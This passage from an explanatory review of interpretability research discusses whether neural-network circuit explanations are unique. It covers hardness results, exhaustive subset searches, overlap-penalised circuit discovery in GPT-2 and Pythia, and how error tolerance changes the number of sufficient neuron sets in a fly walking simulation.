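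All of these results concern the worst case. They do not rule out an efficient search of a particular trained network with helpful structure, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far counts against this. Because the search is NP-complete for known inputs, researchers can translate it into satisfiability, a standard logic problem, and use existing solvers.

The tractable task in the table requires much less than finding a smallest circuit. If the components are removed one at a time, in any order, some single removal must turn a working circuit into a broken one, because the full network works and the empty one does not. A binary search finds such a removal by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 20 tests for a million components. In the hand-built network with the order h1, h3, h2, removing h1 leaves a working circuit of h3 and h2, and then removing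 h3 breaks it. The search therefore returns the circuit of h3 and h2, with h3 as a neuron that it needs.

This guarantee is weak, because the rest of the circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains the mixed record of automated tools that remove one component at a time. These tools run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but they are well suited to finding circuits with at least one necessary part.

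An exhaustive search can still cover a small part of a large network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, for a small chosen group of neurons, it is tractable to check whether the network's output on a known input stays the same no matter which k or fewer of them are removed. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, however large the rest of the network is. In the hand-built network, checking only h1 and h3 would show that the output on (0,1) stays the same if either one is removed alone but changes if both are.

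The list of circuits may also be too long for any algorithm to write out. If the hand-built network had 20 copies of its OR neuron, it would have (2²⁰ − 1)², or about 1.1 trillion, perfect circuits. We can count them with a formula only because we know how the network works.

Showing that an explanation is not unique can be much easier than counting the alternatives. Two circuits that pass the same test are enough to show it, and two greedy searches that remove neurons in different orders may find them. Showing that a circuit is unique requires ruling out all the others, either by testing each one or by a proof that covers them all at once.

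## Searches in larger and pretrained networks

Researchers also look for more than one fitting explanation in networks far too large to search completely. Some search a small part of the network exhaustively. Others look for examples across the whole network without trying to count them all.

### The last layers of a digit classifier

Méloux and colleagues searched part of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST images. The full network has layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, with one input per pixel. They cut the trained network at the first layer of three neurons, ran the training images through the first part, and used the three outputs as inputs to the second part, which has layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. An exhaustive search of this second part found 3,209 valid circuits.

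The second part has 21 connections. Each neuron in its first hidden layer can keep any of 7 non-empty sets of inputs and any of 7 non-empty sets of outputs, or be absent, which makes 50 options. The three neurons give 50³ − 1 = 124,999 distinct circuits. If the search merged duplicates in this way, about one candidate in 39 was valid, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the XOR network with 85 perfect circuits. The task may be easier. A 0 and a 1 look very different, and the first part of the network may already have mostly separated them.

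Méloux and colleagues argue that if the first part of the network contains a valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits, because that circuit can continue into each of the 3,209 in the later part.

The condition always holds because the first part is a circuit of itself and, if we leave it intact, outputs exactly the numbers that the search used. Joining it to each of the 3,209 circuits gives 3,209 circuits of the full network, which all reproduce the full network's answers on the training images.

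The bound is correct but weak, because these circuits differ only in the last 21 of the full network's 117,141 connections. We could reach a far larger number without learning anything more. The corner pixels are blank in every image, so if the network receives 0 for a blank pixel, we can keep or remove each of that pixel's 128 connections without any effect. One such pixel multiplies the number of valid edge masks by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

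Deleting connections that matter in the first part changes the three numbers in the middle, so a second-part circuit that worked on the old numbers may fail on the new ones. The search therefore shows that a larger network can end in a small part with many valid circuits, but it doesn't show whether there are real alternatives in the other 117,120 connections.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

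A pretrained language model has no narrow final layers to cut off and search separately, so a researcher has to choose which neurons to search. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz selected twelve neurons for each question in a set and tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, using models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

The study responds to a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The group matters, but the demonstration doesn't show whether all 18 neurons must be removed to change the answer, or whether removing other neurons could also change it.

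Yavuz wrote questions that take two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz used the easier first question alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") as the source for an interchange intervention, copying the activations of the chosen neurons at the last position of the prompt into a run on the full question.

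The model gives every possible next word a score. Let m₀ be the score of "Scar" minus the score of "Simba" in an ordinary run, and m(S) the same difference after the intervention on a set of neurons S. The effect of the intervention is

$$\Delta(S) = m_0 - m(S)$$

The answer flips to "Simba" when Δ(S) exceeds m₀. Six of the twelve neurons had the strongest individually measured effects, and the other six ranked next by estimated effect.

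| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| All 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 random neurons flip the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset for *The Lion King* | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Smallest flipping subset, all questions | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Two flipping subsets share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

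The smallest flipping subset had a median size of four neurons in Qwen and two in the other models. When two flipping subsets share no neurons, no single neuron in the group is necessary for the flip.

Yavuz identified these separate subsets from the scores and did not check what text the model would then write. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen, Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons. All four subsets produced "Simba" and contained the same two neurons.

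The flip to "Simba" is only partial evidence that the neurons carry the idea of Simba. Copying the same neurons' activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba still reduced the margin by 85% to 92% in the median case, so much of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

The search was exhaustive within each group of twelve neurons, but the models have many thousands. Finding two separate subsets proves that there are alternatives, but a subset that is the only one found in its group may still have alternatives outside it. The selection also favours neurons that have an effect on their own, so it can miss those that only work together.

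### Confidence and the number of alternatives

Separate flipping subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. Across the three models, they existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin m₀ below 4, but for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cutoff of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results. The questions with large margins may also differ from the others in ways besides margin.

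Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern even if the neurons do the same thing in each case. Suppose two neurons each reduce the margin by 3. If the margin is 2, either neuron alone flips the answer, so there are two separate flipping subsets. If the margin is 5, flipping the answer takes both neurons, so there is only one.

But the arithmetic cannot explain every case. If the neurons' effects simply added up and none opposed the flip, two separate subsets could each flip the answer only if the whole group reduced the margin by more than 2m₀. In Llama, the median reduction was 1.89m₀, so at most five of the eleven questions can have exceeded 2m₀, yet seven had separate flipping subsets. For at least two of those seven, either the neurons' effects overlapped, as those of duplicates would, or some of the twelve neurons opposed the flip.

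### A group without question-specific content

Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual checks but seemed to carry no information specific to the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities, such as Paris and Stockholm, in ten questions about capitals. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

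Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, and the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, typically deviating from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model needed the signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it contained information about a particular country.

The same effect appears in the hand-built XOR network if we add a hidden neuron that always outputs 1, give it an output weight of 2, and raise the output threshold from 0.5 to 2.5. The network still computes XOR. Deleting the new neuron makes the output 0 on every input, but copying its activation from one input to another never changes the output. A comparison with random neurons would not reveal that this neuron carries no information about a or b.

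### Circuits that barely overlap

*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, searches a whole language model for circuits that differ as much as possible. Most of its experiments use GPT-2 small, in which about 32,500 connections carry signals from earlier components (attention heads and MLP layers) to later ones.

The search gives each connection e an adjustable number $l_e$. A function σ turns that number into a value between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the search favours keeping the connection. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers to minimise

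$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The first term penalises a circuit that does the task badly, the second penalises a large circuit, and the third penalises a circuit if the rest of the network can do the task without it. An existing method already used these three terms. The new term is

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

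where E is the set of all connections and R is the set that an earlier circuit used. Reusing one of those connections raises the penalty, so the search looks for others.

The main test is indirect object identification, or naming the recipient. The search found two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and one with 1,289. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. With either circuit removed, the rest of the network was right about 46% of the time, close to guessing.

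The two circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that at least one of them used. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes this as close to chance. The overlap was very small, but it was about twice the 46 or so connections that two random selections of the same sizes would share. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%. Even without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by only 18.5% on the main task.

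The circuits looked more alike in their components, sharing 64% of the attention heads and MLP layers they used between them. But each circuit used about 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would share about 54% by the same measure. The 64% overlap is therefore weak evidence that the circuits worked in the same way.

Another result suggests that circuits would differ less under a stricter test. The researchers repeated the search with another method, Edge Pruning. When the search rewarded only the right answer, the lowest overlap between two of its circuits was 6.4%. When the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. Many circuits can choose between two names as the full model does without matching the rest of its output.

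The researchers also found 20 circuits with the overlap penalty, and only 11 of the 7,382 connections appeared in all of them. This number probably makes the circuits look more different than they are, because a connection that each search has a 90% chance of keeping would appear in all 20 circuits only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

### A circuit with three connections

Several discovered circuits had 11 connections in common, and those connections by themselves formed a circuit that was right more than 90% of the time. The researchers searched this circuit exhaustively for the smallest part that preserved the performance and found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. These connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output.

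*All Circuits Lead to Rome* does not explain how such a small circuit does the task, but the wiring suggests a possible shortcut. An attention head uses some inputs to determine which words it reads and others to determine what it takes from them. In this circuit, only the second kind receives a signal, so the head cannot select words according to the prompt, but it can still add up what it takes from all of them. The giver's name appears twice in these prompts and the recipient's only once. If the head lowers the score of every name it reads, it will lower the wrong name (the giver's) more, without having to work out who gave something to whom.

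The researchers removed these connections in every combination to test whether the full model needs them. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one connection, but fell to about 31%, worse than guessing, when they removed any two. The three connections form a single route, which one cut breaks, so the damage from a second cut must involve other routes that use the same connections.

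The paper correctly concludes that none of the three connections is individually indispensable, but the results for the whole set are less clear. When the researchers barred all three, the search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It did find working circuits without them after the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names and treated each order as a separate task. The failed search does not prove that the full task requires at least one of the three connections, but the results do not rule out a common core either.

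The paper attributes the many circuits to coincidences that arise when many contributions are added up, but its theorem does not establish this for GPT-2. The proof needs more possible circuits than combinations of distinguishable results. In the theorem's simplified description, GPT-2 small has only 12 × 13 = 156 connections, and therefore 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. If each prompt has at least two distinguishable results, 156 prompts already have at least 2¹⁵⁶ combinations, so the counting argument no longer guarantees a match. The circuits that the search found are stronger evidence than the theorem.

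### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation, just as several entries on the XOR lists turned out to describe the same thing in different ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Niu also co-wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

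The models' task is to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, the model should predict D. The researchers kept the task the same and varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They ran the search method ACDC three times in every model for each of these five conditions, with new prompts each time. This produced 75 circuits.

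Circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points more, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new prompts rather than from differences in how the models process rare and common words.

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Even so, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each circuit did as well on prompts from the other runs as on prompts from its own run. When tested across bands in the same model, circuits from rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, but circuits from more common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

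The circuits also had a common core, but it is hard to see if only connections that appeared in every condition count. In the largest model, the connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The 20 circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* could have a similar core that the paper's count misses, since it includes only connections that appear in every circuit.

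Another experiment, in which Bayat Makou and colleagues added what they call band-specific connections to the strict core, is harder to interpret. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band that the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. But in every model, the gain on the same band equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added connections were probably everything outside the core, not just those found in a single band. If so, the experiment shows that whole circuits transfer, but not that the connections unique to one band are interchangeable.

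The researchers also applied interchange interventions between bands, copying the model's whole internal state at the last position of the prompt. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time, whether or not the source came from the same band. A high score in a late layer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the state there already contains the answer, however the model arrived at it.

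To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models both to copy from the prompt and to recall a memorised answer. Direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the tests distinguished them. The failure to find separate mechanisms for rare and common words is therefore more convincing, at least for this copying task.

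Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any of them, which can make the circuit seem better than it is. In the study's largest model, the core's accuracy was 85 points higher under this rule than with only the selected connections, so most of its apparent success came from connections outside the circuit.

The two papers' findings are compatible. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searches for circuits with little overlap and finds that very different sets of connections can do the same task, but it does not test whether they do it in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues study a simpler task without trying to reduce the overlap between circuits, and they find one mechanism behind the circuits. They do not show that the two circuits with a 4.1% overlap share a mechanism. Apart from the search among the 11 connections, both papers only find examples,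 so neither can give the total number of circuits.

### How much error to accept

Circuits in large networks rarely match the whole network perfectly, so researchers have to decide how much error to accept. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) shows how this choice can change the number of explanations. It studies a simulation of the neurons that control walking in a fruit fly, with connections taken from a map of a real nervous system. Although the simulation is not a trained network, the aim is also to find which neurons are enough to produce the behaviour.

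The simulation has 4,604 neurons, and it counts as walking when the motor neurons produce a strong enough rhythm. Every candidate set keeps the 144 motor neurons and the neuron that receives the stimulus. An earlier study had found that adding neurons 277, 617 and 1167 was enough. Mahdavi and colleagues measured how much of the rhythm score each set lost, averaged over 32 random settings of the simulation.

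| Neurons kept besides the required 145 | Average loss | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277, 617 and 1167 | 0.017 | passes | passes |
| 277, 617 and 86 | 0.078 | fails | passes |
| A different set of four neurons | 0.090 | fails | passes |

Only the earlier study's set passes with a tolerance of 0.05, but all three sets pass with a tolerance of 0.10. Neuron 1167 seems necessary because removing it from the first set raises the loss to 0.912. But putting neuron 86 in its place brings the loss back down to 0.078, so neuron 1167 can be replaced under the looser tolerance.

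If the loss is measured on the worst of the 32 settings instead of averaged over them, the first set has a loss of 0.332 and fails at both tolerances. Adding neuron 86 to that set, instead of replacing neuron 1167 with it, lowers the worst loss to 0.004. The smallest acceptable set therefore depends on both the error measure and the tolerance.

Raising the tolerance can add sufficient sets, as it did for the circuits of the hand-built XOR network, but it can't remove any, because a set that passes at 0.05 also passes at 0.10. The number of smallest sets can still fall, because a looser tolerance may allow a single set that is smaller than all the others.

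Mahdavi and colleagues enumerated every subset only in toy systems of up to 12 units. In the walking simulation, there are about 14.8 billion ways to choose three neurons in addition to the required 145, and their search tried only a tiny fraction of them. It found three sets that pass at a tolerance of 0.10 and one that passes at 0.05, but there may be more at either tolerance.
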